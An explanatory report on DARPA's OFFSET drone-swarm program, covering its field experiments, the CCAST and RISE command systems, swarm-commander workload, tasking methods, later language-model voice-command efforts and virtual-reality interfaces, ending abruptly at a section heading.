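# DARPA's OFFSET Swarm Field Experiments and the Workload of the Swarm Commander

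## What OFFSET was and how its field experiments were run

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a program run from 2017 to 2021 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military. It aimed to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots in a city. Two industrial teams built complete systems and ran them in mock towns on American military bases. A swarm here is a large, mixed collection of robots that a person commands in groups. Roboticists often reserve the word for large numbers of simple, identical machines modelled on insects, and Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) concede in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that "multi-robot system" would be a more accurate name for what they built.

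DARPA started OFFSET to help troops operate in cities. Tall buildings and narrow streets block radio links and lines of sight, and troops in a town they do not control cannot count on having supplies or knowing the terrain. Infantry already used robots there to scout and to clear buildings. DARPA argued in *OFFSET Envisions Swarm Capabilities for Small Urban Ground Units* (2016) that these robots would be far more useful if troops could control scores of them.

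DARPA issued the formal call for proposals in February 2017. SAM Daily's *OFFensive Swarm Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (2017) reprints the call, whose stated goal was a "swarm system architecture" that would exist both in a realistic game and on physical robots, and that would speed up the invention of swarm tactics. In OFFSET, a tactic is a named group behaviour, such as surveying a building, that a person can order with one command. DARPA was therefore paying mainly for software and a way of working, and used the robots to test them. The program page, DARPA's *OFFSET*, lists what each system needed: an interface for monitoring and directing hundreds of robots in real time, a virtual world where players could try out tactics and compete on a leaderboard, and a shared library of tactics that outsiders could add to.

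### From one soldier per robot to fifty aircraft for two people

Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET for DARPA, told the Army reporter Ethan Steinquest that many military robots still needed one soldier each when the program ended, and that one soldier might manage a handful in the near term. A robot steered by joystick needs its own operator because someone who is steering it and watching its camera feed has little attention left for a second machine. Controlling 250 robots this way would take 250 operators, more people than a typical infantry company has. Chung did not want them "running around with joysticks in their hands, heads down" (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). He also doubted that lessons from controlling one robot, or five, would carry over to a hundred.

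Chung had some evidence that one person could manage many aircraft. On August 27, 2015, his group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where he was an assistant professor, flew 50 small aircraft at once at Camp Roberts, up from 30 five weeks earlier. The aircraft flew in two sub-swarms of 25, followed leaders and exchanged information by radio, while two operators managed the behaviour and health of them all, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015). That is 25 aircraft per person, compared with one under the older practice.

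Taranta and colleagues call this work a direct predecessor of OFFSET. The swarm's behaviours were basic, and it had no ground robots. OFFSET added ground robots, streets, building interiors, simulated enemies and a mission whose next step depended on what the robots found.

### The teams

DARPA gave the main contracts to two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN Technologies and the other by Northrop Grumman. Each was to be a "swarm systems integrator", responsible for everything from the interface to the robots, as DARPA's *OFFSET "Sprinters" Encouraged to Share Innovative Ideas for Swarm Systems* (2017) explains. The Raytheon BBN team, which included people from Oregon State University and the company SIFT, built CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). Northrop Grumman built RISE (Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem).

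The two teams used the title "swarm commander" differently. In CCAST the swarm commander was the one person who issued commands to the robots. In RISE the commander decided what to do, and a second person, the swarm operator, entered the commands.

Smaller contractors joined for short projects that DARPA called sprints and planned to run about every six months. Each sprint had a theme, such as tactics, autonomy or human-swarm teaming. The "sprinters", mostly university groups and small firms, built a component and fitted it into one or both of the large systems. For the first sprint, DARPA asked for tactics that 50 robots could use to isolate a target within two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes. According to Chung's briefing *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (2021), there had been 35 such efforts by March 2021.

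The parts varied widely. Soar Technology wrote software for searching inside a building with several robots at once. Sentien Robotics built a trailer that automatically stored, charged, launched and recovered drones. Michigan Tech Research Institute simulated a through-wall scanner that did not exist. Real aircraft flew around real buildings while software generated the floor plans that such a scanner might have returned.

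The Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy research center acting as a third party, wrote the mission scenarios, fitted out the mock towns and ran the software that recorded what the swarms detected. DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) reports that after each run, the experimentation team gave the integrators data and an analysis, which they used to change their approach for the next run. The trials were thus part test and part development, and a team's later runs benefited from what it had learned on the same ground a day or two before.

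### The field experiments

The program's outdoor trials were labeled FX-1 to FX-6, for "field experiment". In the table, the missions, the planned swarm sizes and the dates up to FX-5 come from Chung's schedule, except for FX-0, an indoor rehearsal listed by Taranta and colleagues. The date of FX-6 and the numbers for CCAST at FX-3 and FX-4 come from *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), the CCAST team's study of its own commanders. The only figure for FX-2 is "dozens" of vehicles, from a Northrop Grumman announcement published by ASDNews (2019).

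| Trial | Date | Place | Mission | Swarm size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | Fire department training site, New York | Indoor test of robots and software | – |
| FX-1 | October 22–25, 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Isolate an urban objective | 50 planned |
| FX-2 | June 5–13, 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Isolate an urban objective | 50 planned; RISE used "dozens" |
| FX-3 | December 7–19, 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Conduct an urban raid | 100 planned; CCAST used up to 55 aircraft and 30 ground robots |
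| FX-4 | August 1–12, 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Conduct an urban raid | 100 planned; CCAST used up to 50 aircraft and 60 ground robots |
| FX-5 | January 2021 (cancelled) | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Seize key urban terrain | 250 planned |
| FX-6 | November 3–19, 2021 | Fort Campbell, Kentucky and Tennessee | Seize key urban terrain | 250 planned; fleets of 183 (CCAST) and 274 (RISE) |

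FX-4 almost certainly took place in August 2020, although Taranta and colleagues date it to June. Chung's schedule gives exact days in August, and DARPA's announcement of September 18 describes the tests as recent.

DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) refers to six field experiments, although FX-5 never took place, which Taranta and colleagues attribute to Covid-19. The six include FX-0, because the article's list of sites includes the New York fire department's training ground, where FX-0 was held. A year earlier, DARPA had called FX-4 the fourth of six planned experiments and had left New York out. OFFSET therefore held five outdoor trials and one indoor rehearsal.

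From the first pair of trials to the last, DARPA planned to increase the swarm from 50 robots to 250 and the area from about two city blocks to about eight. The planned duration rose more steeply, from 15–30 minutes to between four and six hours. DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) describes FX-2 runs of up to 30 minutes in which the robots had to find and surround a mock city hall, secure an object inside it and then secure the building, all while watching the surrounding streets. A commander can get through half an hour on concentration alone, but several hours also bring tiredness and a stream of returning, broken and idle robots to deal with. The longest sessions at FX-6 lasted three and a half hours, somewhat short of the plan.

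FX-6 also moved. In March 2021 DARPA still planned to hold it that summer at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, whose mock town both teams knew from FX-4. It took place in November at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, in a more compact, more densely built town.

### The mission at Fort Campbell

The town at Fort Campbell, the Cassidy training site, is about 305 metres across and has some forty-five buildings, including a church, a mosque, an embassy and a row of town houses. Curbs, trees and power lines fill much of the space between them. In the scenario, intelligence indicated that a weaponized contagion was being developed somewhere in the buildings. Friendly forces held the south end, and the swarm was to attack from there.

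The Navy center divided the mission into four phases. In phase 0 the swarm deployed and gathered intelligence. Phase 1 was combat and the isolation of the main targets, phase 2 was a raid, and phase 3 was the seizure of key parts of the town. The later phases depended on the earlier ones because nobody on the team knew at the start where the "high-value targets" were. CCAST similarly prepared a mission plan before a session, with tactics that the commander could release in stages. The swarm would first survey the buildings broadly, then search for the target using the survey's findings, and finally try to secure it.

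Instead of using actors to play the enemy, the organizers put up 1,901 printed codes called AprilTags, compared with 811 at FX-4. AprilTags look like coarse square barcodes, and a robot's camera can read them much more easily than it can recognize a real person or a hidden bomb. Each tag represented what the teams called an artifact, such as a building label, a civilian, a clue, an explosive device, a hostile fighter or a medic. Some tags had a smaller tag nested inside. From a distance, a robot could read only the outer code, which gave a general category such as "person". It had to come closer to read the inner code, which showed whether the person was friendly, harmless or hostile. Twenty-six of the tags at FX-6 could change during the mission.

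Many artifacts were passive, there only for a robot's camera to detect. Behind the active ones, the organizers placed small computers with short-range Bluetooth radios, 136 in all. Every robot also carried a radio, which stood in for a weapon or other payload. A typical encounter began when a robot's camera read a tag and its software looked up the number in a table. If the tag marked an explosive device and the robot carried the "electronic warfare" payload, the robot could move in and disable the device by radio. A robot with an "anti-personnel" payload could do the same to hostile fighters. Some artifacts could be defeated only by several robots acting at once with the right mix of payloads. A device or fighter could also act first and neutralize any robot that came within range.

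Neutralization suspended a robot from the mission without damaging it. Adams and colleagues explain that the robot dropped its tactic and could do nothing further for the mission until a medic revived it, although it could still move. CCAST's neutralized ground robots drove to a medic if the swarm had already found one, and otherwise went back to the launch zone. Neutralized aircraft always flew back and landed.

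The hazards at FX-6 neutralized large numbers of robots before they got far into the town, so a person called the "mobile medic" walked through the launch zone with a Bluetooth device and revived the aircraft lying there. For safety, the medic had to wait until most of the aircraft had landed. A commander could therefore lose much of the swarm in the first minutes, get it back in one batch, and have to assign it tasks again.

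Each team ran its swarm in shifts, which were continuous sessions of one to three and a half hours. The teams used the first shifts of the event to connect systems and do dry runs. Before a mission run, Northrop Grumman had about an hour to lay out its robots, agree on a plan, test the radio links and brief the organizers. CCAST could add simulated robots to the physical ones, and its commander handled both in the same way. On November 16, about 35 invited visitors from military and other agencies came to watch. In the last days, DARPA surprised both teams by having them run their swarms at the same time, each in its own part of the town.

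### The robots

Nearly all the air and ground vehicles were small commercial products, to which the teams added sensors and computers where necessary. The table lists the vehicle types in the CCAST fleet, with approximate prices and sizes from *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023).

| Robot | Type | Price | Size | Indoor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DR Solo | Multirotor aircraft | $750 | 26 × 19 cm | No |
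| ModalAI VOXL m500 | Multirotor aircraft | $2,300 | 39 × 39 cm | No |
| ModalAI Seeker | Multirotor aircraft | $2,700 | 19 × 19 cm | Yes |
| Aion R1 | Ground robot | $3,600 | 43 × 49 cm | Yes |
| Uvify IFO-S | Multirotor aircraft | $3,900 | 28 × 28 cm | Yes |

At these prices, the 183 robots CCAST brought to FX-6 cost roughly $450,000 in total. Northrop Grumman relied on two of the same models, the IFO-S and the R1, and added a fixed-wing aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. This aircraft can stay up longer than a multirotor but needs a lot of room to turn, so it suits surveillance from high above the roofs.

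The low price was deliberate, because it made large numbers affordable, but it also brought weaknesses. The worst was the aircraft's short battery life. CCAST's aircraft flew for 10 to 20 minutes, or less if they had to hover in front of a wall looking for tags, and then returned by themselves so that a team member could change the battery. An aircraft in constant use would need between ten and twenty changes in a three-and-a-half-hour shift. The ground robots could last a whole shift on one charge.

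Another weakness was positioning, because the robots navigated outdoors by GPS, which could be off by up to five metres, many times their own width. CCAST therefore kept robots five metres apart in the launch zone. At that spacing, 250 robots fill a square about 75 metres on a side, a quarter of the width of the town. Brown and Adams report that DARPA deliberately kept the launch zone small to make the teams work out how to get many robots out of a cramped space.

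### Why workload was the central worry

Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's capacity to think, see, hear, speak and move. Performance tends to fall when workload exceeds that capacity, a state known as overload, and also when workload is very low. Adams and colleagues described the general concern as whether commanding a swarm of this kind would tax one human "to the breaking point". Until FX-6, nobody had published workload measurements from a real swarm on a real mission.

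There was a good reason to expect trouble. Earlier research, which Taranta and colleagues review, had found that one operator could handle about eight to twelve robots. A simple formula, due to Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, shows where such a limit comes from. Let *NT* ("neglect time") be how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and *IT* ("interaction time") how long the person needs to deal with it. The number of robots that one person can keep going, the fan-out, is then

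fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

If a robot needs five seconds of attention and can then run alone for 50, the fan-out is 11, in line with the earlier findings. With the same five seconds of attention, a fan-out of 250 would require each robot to run alone for nearly 21 minutes, longer than CCAST's aircraft could stay in the air. The formula also overestimates fan-out because it treats the robots as identical and independent. When robots have to coordinate, such as when two push opposite corners of a box, the person must keep switching between them, and the effort can grow faster than the number of robots.

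Better autonomy lets a robot go longer without its commander, but on these figures it could not have been enough by itself, because the aircraft had to land after 10 to 20 minutes. In a flight of that length, a fan-out of 250 leaves the commander about two to five seconds for each robot, with no pause before the next. The interaction time therefore had to shrink as well. Taranta and colleagues point out that one way to shrink it is to make one command serve many robots, which spreads the time spent giving the command over all of them.

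## How one command becomes the movements of many robots

One command can direct fifty robots only if software works out what each robot has to do. Both OFFSET teams arranged that software in levels that DARPA had sketched in its 2017 call for proposals. The top level is the mission's need, such as finding out who is holding a block of buildings. A person turns the need into tactics. Each tactic breaks down into primitives, the basic actions of a single robot, and each primitive runs on algorithms, the programs that read the robot's sensors and drive its motors.

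Taranta and colleagues illustrate the levels with a RISE tactic called "overhead scan", which divides an area into smaller regions and issues a "move-to" primitive for each one. Move-to relies on algorithms that estimate the robot's position, plan a path and avoid obstacles. A second primitive runs throughout, analysing sensor data and exchanging information with other robots, and a third can interrupt the move to deal with a threat that the robot cannot escape. Tactics can also contain other tactics. One for breaching a building might consist of surveillance, then entry, then a search of the rooms.

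An order at the top of this chain can be very short. In "hold position", a RISE tactic whose code the team published in full, the operator draws a line around a building. The program places points at equal distances along the line, works out which way a robot at each point must face to look inward, and creates one move-to for each point. The default is eight robots. To use twenty, the operator changes that one number, and the program spaces twenty points along the same line.

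### Calling a play

This way of giving orders draws heavily on "playbook" control, named after the set moves of sports teams. A captain calls a play by name, and the players already know roughly what to do. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023), which covers CCAST's virtual-reality command interface, describes a play as a general pattern of action with an objective and some limits. The person calling the play can specify as many details as they like, and automation fills in the rest within those limits. A commander can therefore give a bare order when busy and add detail when there is time.

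Walker and colleagues call OFFSET's tactics "a more narrow version of plays", apparently because tactics allow less freedom. Their example of a full play, "Monitor Target", has several methods of reaching its goal, whereas a tactic is closer to one method with adjustable settings.

Researchers use a notation from computer science to compare the effort that different kinds of command require. O(*n*) means that the effort grows in proportion to *n*. A person who steers *n* independent robots has O(*n*) work, since each robot needs separate attention. If the person must also manage how the robots interact, the work can approach O(*n*²), because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If one order covers the whole group and the robots manage the interactions themselves, the work can come close to O(1), which means it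 stays the same however large the group is.

The fan-out formula divides a person's time among robots that need attention one by one. Walker and colleagues argue that it stops applying once the commander treats the swarm as a single entity. It can then even help to leave the swarm alone for a while, because a group that is still spreading out towards one goal has to start settling again if a new order arrives too early. Researchers call this effect "neglect benevolence". In OFFSET this applied mainly to the big aerial surveys early in a mission. Later, the commander more often dealt with individual robots, and the fan-out formula applied again.

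The flat curve also depends on the lower levels working properly. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators could not supervise more than a few aircraft that lacked path planning and obstacle avoidance. O(1) describes only the work of giving one order, so a commander who has to give many orders, or repair many failed ones, can still run out of time.

### CCAST: a plan released in stages

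CCAST's team did much of the commanding before a shift began, by building the mission plan in a planning program and testing it on simulated robots. Adams and colleagues describe the plan as a tree of nodes, each holding one or more tactics. A tactic could start when the mission started, when an earlier tactic finished, or when the commander or a program sent a signal. The phases of the mission began on such signals.

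Once the robots were powered on in the launch zone, the software matched the roles in the plan to the robots that had joined the network. This let the team write a plan without knowing exactly which machines would be working that day.

During the shift, the commander opened signals and called extra tactics by hand. Both kinds of order went to the dispatcher, the central program that turned a tactic into instructions for robots. The commander could select individual robots by call sign, select a group by its label, or leave the choice to the dispatcher. Explicit selection gave the most control but took longer. When the choice was left to the dispatcher, it chose the unassigned robots with the necessary equipment that were nearest to the tactic's location. Distance probably mattered most for ground robots, because they waited where they had finished their last tactic, while the aircraft flew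 back to the launch zone.

Each robot planned its own route on board rather than receiving one from the dispatcher. It used a version of RT-RRT* (real-time rapidly exploring random tree), which picks random points around the robot and links each one to a growing tree of possible paths if no obstacle is in the way. The program keeps revising the tree as the robot moves and its surroundings change. Brown and Adams note that the randomness leads different robots to find different paths, which is useful when dozens of them leave the same car park together. If an aircraft could not find a path, for instance because another aircraft was in the way, it hovered and kept trying until it found one or its battery ran so low that it had to return home.

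#### The building survey

Surveying the exterior of a building was a main task in CCAST's opening phase. Each survey needed five aircraft, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.

Suppose the commander orders a survey of the church, specifying only the tactic and the building. The dispatcher finds the five nearest free aircraft with the right cameras, whatever their make. They take off and climb, each to a height that the software picks at random (between 25 and 50 metres at FX-6), and plan their routes as they rise. They cross the town above the roofs and treetops. At the church, the four with forward-facing cameras come down, often to within a few metres of the ground, and look for printed codes on the walls, while the fifth inspects the roof. Each then returns to the spot it took off from.

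Aircraft with low batteries could also be replaced without the commander's involvement. If a tactic required constant presence, the aircraft requested a replacement and stayed until it arrived. If the tactic could tolerate a gap, the aircraft handed the job back to the dispatcher and flew home, and the dispatcher sent another. An order could therefore continue through several aircraft, as long as people in the launch zone kept changing batteries.

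A survey always takes five aircraft, however, so the number of surveys has to grow with the swarm, from twelve for sixty aircraft to twenty-four for 120. Bundling the surveys held down the commander's effort. Before FX-6, Brown and Adams simulated plans in which sixty aircraft flew twelve surveys, released in one, two, three, four or six waves. The waves were 90 seconds apart so that each could clear the launch zone before the next took off. A script triggered the waves in the simulations, but in a real shift the commander usually did this. The commander would then need between one and six actions to launch all sixty aircraft.

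Someone still had to choose the twelve buildings, sort them into regions and assign the first wave to the farthest ones. CCAST moved that work to the hours before the shift, when nothing was flying and simulation could still reveal a mistake. This saved work during the mission, but only while events stayed close to the plan, since a building that nobody had thought of needed a new order.

### RISE: jobs and bids

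Northrop Grumman's system distributed the work by auction. The operator chose a tactic and drew the area or route for it, and both went to a central program called PyC2. For an overhead scan, PyC2 first used the nearest area on the map as the one the operator meant. It then split the tactic into jobs and announced them to the swarm by radio.

Each available robot answered with a bid, a number its software computed from the job type, distance, battery, vehicle state and a few other factors. PyC2 compared the bids, gave each job to a robot and broadcast the assignments. Robots without a job kept answering new announcements, and several tactics could be open for bidding at once.

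With either an auction or CCAST's dispatcher, the swarm commander doesn't have to choose which robot to send. CCAST's dispatcher made the choice centrally, based on equipment and distance, while each robot in RISE's auction assessed its own suitability and also took its battery and health into account. A nearby aircraft with a nearly flat battery could therefore bid poorly and lose the job to one farther away with more charge.

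RISE's robots could also settle assignments among themselves, using software written by Heron Systems, one of the smaller contractors. The team ran it at Fort Benning in place of its own auction. A robot that had lost contact with the command station could still take on work if it could reach other robots. Taranta and colleagues nevertheless preferred central assignment because it made clear which robots would do what and kept radio traffic down. Traffic was a serious concern because the team had already found that the standard messaging software for its robots broke down beyond a few tens of machines on a shared radio network.

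Because PyC2 assigned tasks centrally, nobody could command the swarm if PyC2 failed, and nobody could give a robot a new task if PyC2 lost contact with it. The team planned to solve these problems by running PyC2 on the robots themselves.

In RISE, PyC2 could suggest a path for a robot from a grid map that marked buildings and any no-go zones the operator had drawn. The robot could follow the suggestion while its own software dealt with anything moving nearby.

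The operator could also chain tactics, so that one began when another had succeeded. A tactic could also wait for two others to succeed, start if either of them did, or start only if an earlier one failed. The last option let the operator plan for a setback in advance, when there was time to think.

#### The opening plan at FX-6

Taranta and colleagues published one of the plans that RISE used to begin a mission at Fort Campbell. The plan consisted of nine tactics, three of which were timers that started the other six.

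| Start | Tactics | What they set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 timer, 1 high-altitude scan | Three fixed-wing aircraft over one large area |
| After 1 minute | 1 timer, 3 overhead scans | Multirotor aircraft over three smaller areas |
| After 2 minutes | 1 timer, 2 deployments | Ground robots, sent to two zones in the north of the town |

The plan also contained 14 drawn parameters, which were shapes on the map that set where the actions should happen. They included the areas to scan, the northern zones and the routes to them. Without a drawn route, the ground robots might have taken a shorter way through the town. A recovery point marked where multirotor aircraft with low batteries should land. The operator also had to draw no-go zones around trees, because the digital map of the town didn't include the trees.

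The operator deployed every available robot with these 23 inputs. If the plan had launched the 174 robots that RISE ran at its peak, that would have been seven or eight robots per input. The number of inputs depended on the layout of the town and the structure of the plan, so the operator could have sent twice as many aircraft to scan the same three areas without drawing another line on the map.

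The figure makes the system look slightly better than it is, because it describes an opening that the operator entered before the mission, when the swarm had not yet met any opposition. After that, the commander mostly asked for further scans of areas and buildings, each of which took a new command. The whole event required only 13 different tactics, which Taranta and colleagues attribute partly to the limits of the robots. If the robots had navigated well enough to storm and secure buildings, the operator would have needed more tactics to direct them.

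New tactics could save work if the team could write them quickly. Before PyC2, writing a new tactic took weeks because its code was split between the interface and the robots. With PyC2, it took hours. For example, RISE's aircraft had been landing at any clear spot when their batteries ran low, and during FX-6 the team decided that it would be easier to collect them from one place. Within two hours, the developers changed the landing tactic to send all the aircraft to a single recovery point on the map and tested it in simulation. More than seventy aircraft used the new tactic the same day.

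### An order that leaves out the number of robots

CCAST's survey has the number five built into it, and RISE's scans have a setting for the number of robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that doesn't specify the number of robots. The method is "scale-invariant", meaning that the operator gives the same order to ten robots as to fifty. Meyer and colleagues tested it with Raytheon BBN's mission-planning software.

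The operator shades a map to show where the swarm should explore and what to avoid. Places to explore receive the value 1 and places to avoid receive 0. If the operator marks both kinds, unmarked places receive 0.5. After scaling, the map becomes a target distribution, written *φ*, which sets the share of the swarm's time that each place should get. If a market square has three times the weight of a car park, and nothing else has any, a lone robot should spend 45 minutes of every hour in the square. A swarm of forty can meet the same target by keeping about thirty robots there at any moment.

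The robots' task is to make the time they actually spend match the target, a property that mathematicians call ergodicity. To measure the mismatch, the software describes both the target and the robots' paths as sums of cosine waves laid across the map, much as one can describe a sound as a sum of pure tones. Let *φₖ* be the amount of wave *k* in the target, and *cₖ* the amount of the same wave in the paths. Apart from a constant factor, the mismatch is

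*E* = Σₖ *Λₖ* (*cₖ* − *φₖ*)²

It falls to zero when the two match. On a flat map the weight *Λₖ* equals (1 + |*k*|²)^(−3/2), where *k* is a pair of whole numbers that counts how often the wave varies in each direction. An error in the broad wave (1, 0) therefore adds about 47 times as much to the mismatch as an equal error in the finer wave (3, 4), so the method prioritizes the rough division of the swarm between districts over the details within them.

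The size of the swarm, *N*, enters only through *cₖ*:

*cₖ* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (1/*T*) ∫ *Fₖ*(*xⱼ*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *Fₖ* is the wave, *xⱼ*(*t*) is the position of robot *j* at time *t*, and *T* is the length of the period considered. The integral, divided by *T*, gives the average height of the wave along one robot's path, and the sum, divided by *N*, averages this over all the robots. Because the result is an average, its scale doesn't depend on the number of robots, and the software can compare it with the same target for ten robots or fifty.

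Each robot then computes the movements that will reduce *E*. It uses only its own position and dynamics and the *cₖ* values that the others send, so the computing load on each robot does not rise as the swarm grows. A robot that loses contact can continue alone, but it may waste effort on places that others have already covered. In the field, the ground robots used RT-RRT* to avoid obstacles, as CCAST did.

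#### What the tests found

In simulation, Meyer and colleagues gave swarms of 10, 25 and 50 robots the same map, with two areas to explore and two to avoid. All three swarms matched the target after about 1,200 seconds. In another run, an electromagnetic pulse disabled all the robots in one of two target areas, about half the swarm. (The paper gives the swarm's original size as 50 in one place and 25 in another.) The mismatch with the target jumped, and the surviving robots then divided themselves between both areas again without a new order. An operator using explicit selection would have had to notice the gap and choose robots to fill it.

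The swarm's results still depend on its size. In a test with simulated AprilTags scattered over the map, a swarm of 50 robots had found the most tags after 900 seconds, and a swarm of 10 had found the fewest. The operator can keep the same plan after losing many robots, but will probably learn less from it.

There is much less evidence from real robots. At FX-3, the team lost two of its four ground robots to hardware trouble, and the other two adjusted their paths to cover the operator's areas. In a second trial, the researchers typed in a high-value target, and the robots converged towards it. When the researchers then relabelled the target as a hazard, the robots took about 40 seconds to get clear. The robots also kept covering the ground during long radio network outages. This surprised the researchers, who had an intuition about the cause but no proof. None of these tests measured the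 operator's workload.

The method also suits only some orders. It can specify how much attention each place should get, which is most of what a search requires. A building survey, however, needs particular robots in particular positions, with one camera on each wall and another over the roof, and a map of desired attention does not specify that. The two approaches would work well together, with coverage for the broad search and tactics for the jobs that follow.

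### Orders in plain language

All these methods still required a person to choose the right tactic or draw the right map, and to know how the software would interpret it. Much of the work since then has tried to use language models for this step. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that can turn a commander's speech, text or touch into action by many vehicles at once (DIU, 2026). According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, the challenge aims to let any member of the armed forces give the orders in plain English.

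A month later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two companies the Pentagon had selected to compete to develop voice-controlled swarm software. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate the commander's words into digital instructions, and would not be used for operating the swarm or for targeting. In OFFSET's terms, the model would take over the step from mission need to tactic, and other software would handle the remaining steps.

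*CommandSwarm* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. The system turns a spoken or written order into English and runs a safety check on it. A language model then writes a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions for what the robots should do under which conditions. The model may use only primitives from an approved list, and a conventional program checks the tree before a simulated swarm carries it out. Much like OFFSET's library of tactics, the list limits the robots to what engineers have already built, whatever the person orders.

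There is some evidence that this scaffolding is necessary. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and Gigli (2026) tested six language models on four simulated drone missions. Without software to supervise execution and a structured link to the drones, the general-purpose models had trouble carrying out even simple tasks reliably. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (October 2026) reports much better results from a system that turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. The drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions run with three models.

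One sentence is much less to enter than nine tactics and 14 drawings, but it carries less information. RISE's operator drew the ground robots' routes and the zones around the trees. An operator giving a spoken order would have to describe these or leave them to the software. The operator must then check the resulting plan, which also takes effort, and a mistake in it may be harder to spot than a misplaced line on a map. *UAV-SwarmAgent* describes plans to compare spoken-style instructions with manual route planning, measuring planning time, workload and error detection, and to move from simulation to real aircraft.

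## What the commander sees and does: virtual-reality and sketch interfaces

OFFSET's commanders gave nearly all their orders by hand, pointing, clicking or drawing on a model of the town. Timothy Chung had expected a wider mix of methods. In C4ISRNET's *Small drones have big advantages but they require strategy* (2017), he suggested that dots on a screen might suit some tactics, and that interactions with a swarm were rich enough to merit virtual reality, augmented reality or a spoken assistant like Siri. Raytheon BBN's commander wore a virtual-reality headset. Northrop Grumman built a drawing interface that ran on headsets, tablets and laptops, and its operator chose the laptop at FX-6.

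### A model town within arm's reach

I3 (Immersive Interaction Interface), CCAST's command interface, ran on gaming equipment. The commander wore a Valve Index headset and a chest tracker and held a controller in each hand, while beacons on tripods let the system track the commander's movements. In virtual reality, the commander stood over a miniature of the town, which Walker and colleagues call a sand table, after the trays of sand officers use to model terrain. To build it, the team laid aerial photographs over an elevation map, added the outlines of buildings and obstacles, and then added a detailed 3D model made from photographs of the site, often only a few days old.

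The commander used the left hand to control the view of the model town. While holding down the trigger, the commander could move the controller to drag the model, turn it with the joystick, and slide a thumb to make it larger or smaller. This made it possible to look down on all the buildings at once and, a moment later, see a single doorway at eye level. The commander used the right hand to point, work the menus, and draw points, lines and areas.

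In the first version, the table stood in the middle of a virtual control room with large displays on the walls. People leaned awkwardly over the table as if it were solid, and the display they needed was sometimes behind them. SIFT, the company that built I3, gradually removed the room and moved the information onto the model or onto small panels that travelled with the commander.

Each robot appeared as a small generic drone or rover. When the commander touched one with the right-hand cursor, a symbol opened with bars for battery charge and radio link, an icon for the payload (a lightning bolt meant electronic warfare) and another for the current task. A dashed grey box marked a simulated robot. The commander could also see the robot's planned route and any tactics waiting in its queue. The queue could show that a robot that seemed to be ignoring an order was still finishing a higher-priority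 one. Robots working on the same tactic shared a shaded cloud, so the commander could see and select five drones around a church, for example, as one object.

When a robot's camera read the code for a hostile fighter or a bomb, an icon appeared on the model with a ring marking the distance at which the threat could neutralize a robot. The ring's radius was fixed, but the range of the Bluetooth signal it represented varied with walls and reflections, so threats sometimes neutralized robots outside the ring.

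A strip at the top of the view showed the number of robots and whether their data was arriving. A list over the commander's left shoulder showed the running tactics and let the commander stop any of them. Another over the right shoulder showed hazards and the status of each. Hundreds of updates came in every second, so the designers had to decide in advance what to leave out. Hostile fighters stayed visible from any distance, civilians appeared only when the commander leaned in close, and codes that only helped robots navigate were normally hidden.

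A synthetic voice announced when a tactic started, finished or failed, and other sounds marked discoveries and losses. The discovery sound helped when there was little to find but became a nuisance when there was a lot. Commanders often ignored the audio because they were already listening to a colleague beside them and to the safety crew, usually in a room with poor acoustics.

### One order, from pointing to launch

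Suppose the first survey missed part of the church, and the commander wants drones to look again. The commander pulls the church close with the left hand, puts the right-hand cursor on it and opens the context menu, which lists whatever is near the cursor, closest first. The commander clicks once to select the church and again to select the survey tactic. I3 then sends the dispatcher a request, with default values for everything the commander did not set, such as the range of flying heights.

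If the dispatcher cannot find five suitable drones, the voice announces "Surveil failed" and the tactic's marker on the model changes. If it finds them, the drones plan their routes and take off.

Walker and colleagues' figure of two clicks counts only the commander's manual input. Team members walked among the parked drones to change batteries, so the commander also had to check that everyone was clear before a launch, and the team announced take-offs over the safety radio channel.

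Ordering the same survey another way could take the commander far more effort. Adams and colleagues describe three ways of calling a tactic, listed in the table from most effort to least.

| Way of calling a tactic | What the commander does | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Full order | Chooses the tactic, the target and the individual robots from the menus | Default settings |
| Pre-filled order | Points at a building or robot, checks the order that opens, changes it if necessary and confirms it | One or more parts of the order, such as the target |
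| Instant order | Points and picks the tactic | The robots and all other details |

Adams and colleagues give no times for the three, but the difference in time must grow with the number of robots. An instant order takes two clicks for five drones, the same as for one. To fill the survey by hand, the commander has to check drones one by one to find five that are charged, in contact and carrying the right cameras. One of the two CCAST commanders called this "not only tedious, but error prone". They still did it when they had reason to distrust the dispatcher's choice.

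### The case for a headset

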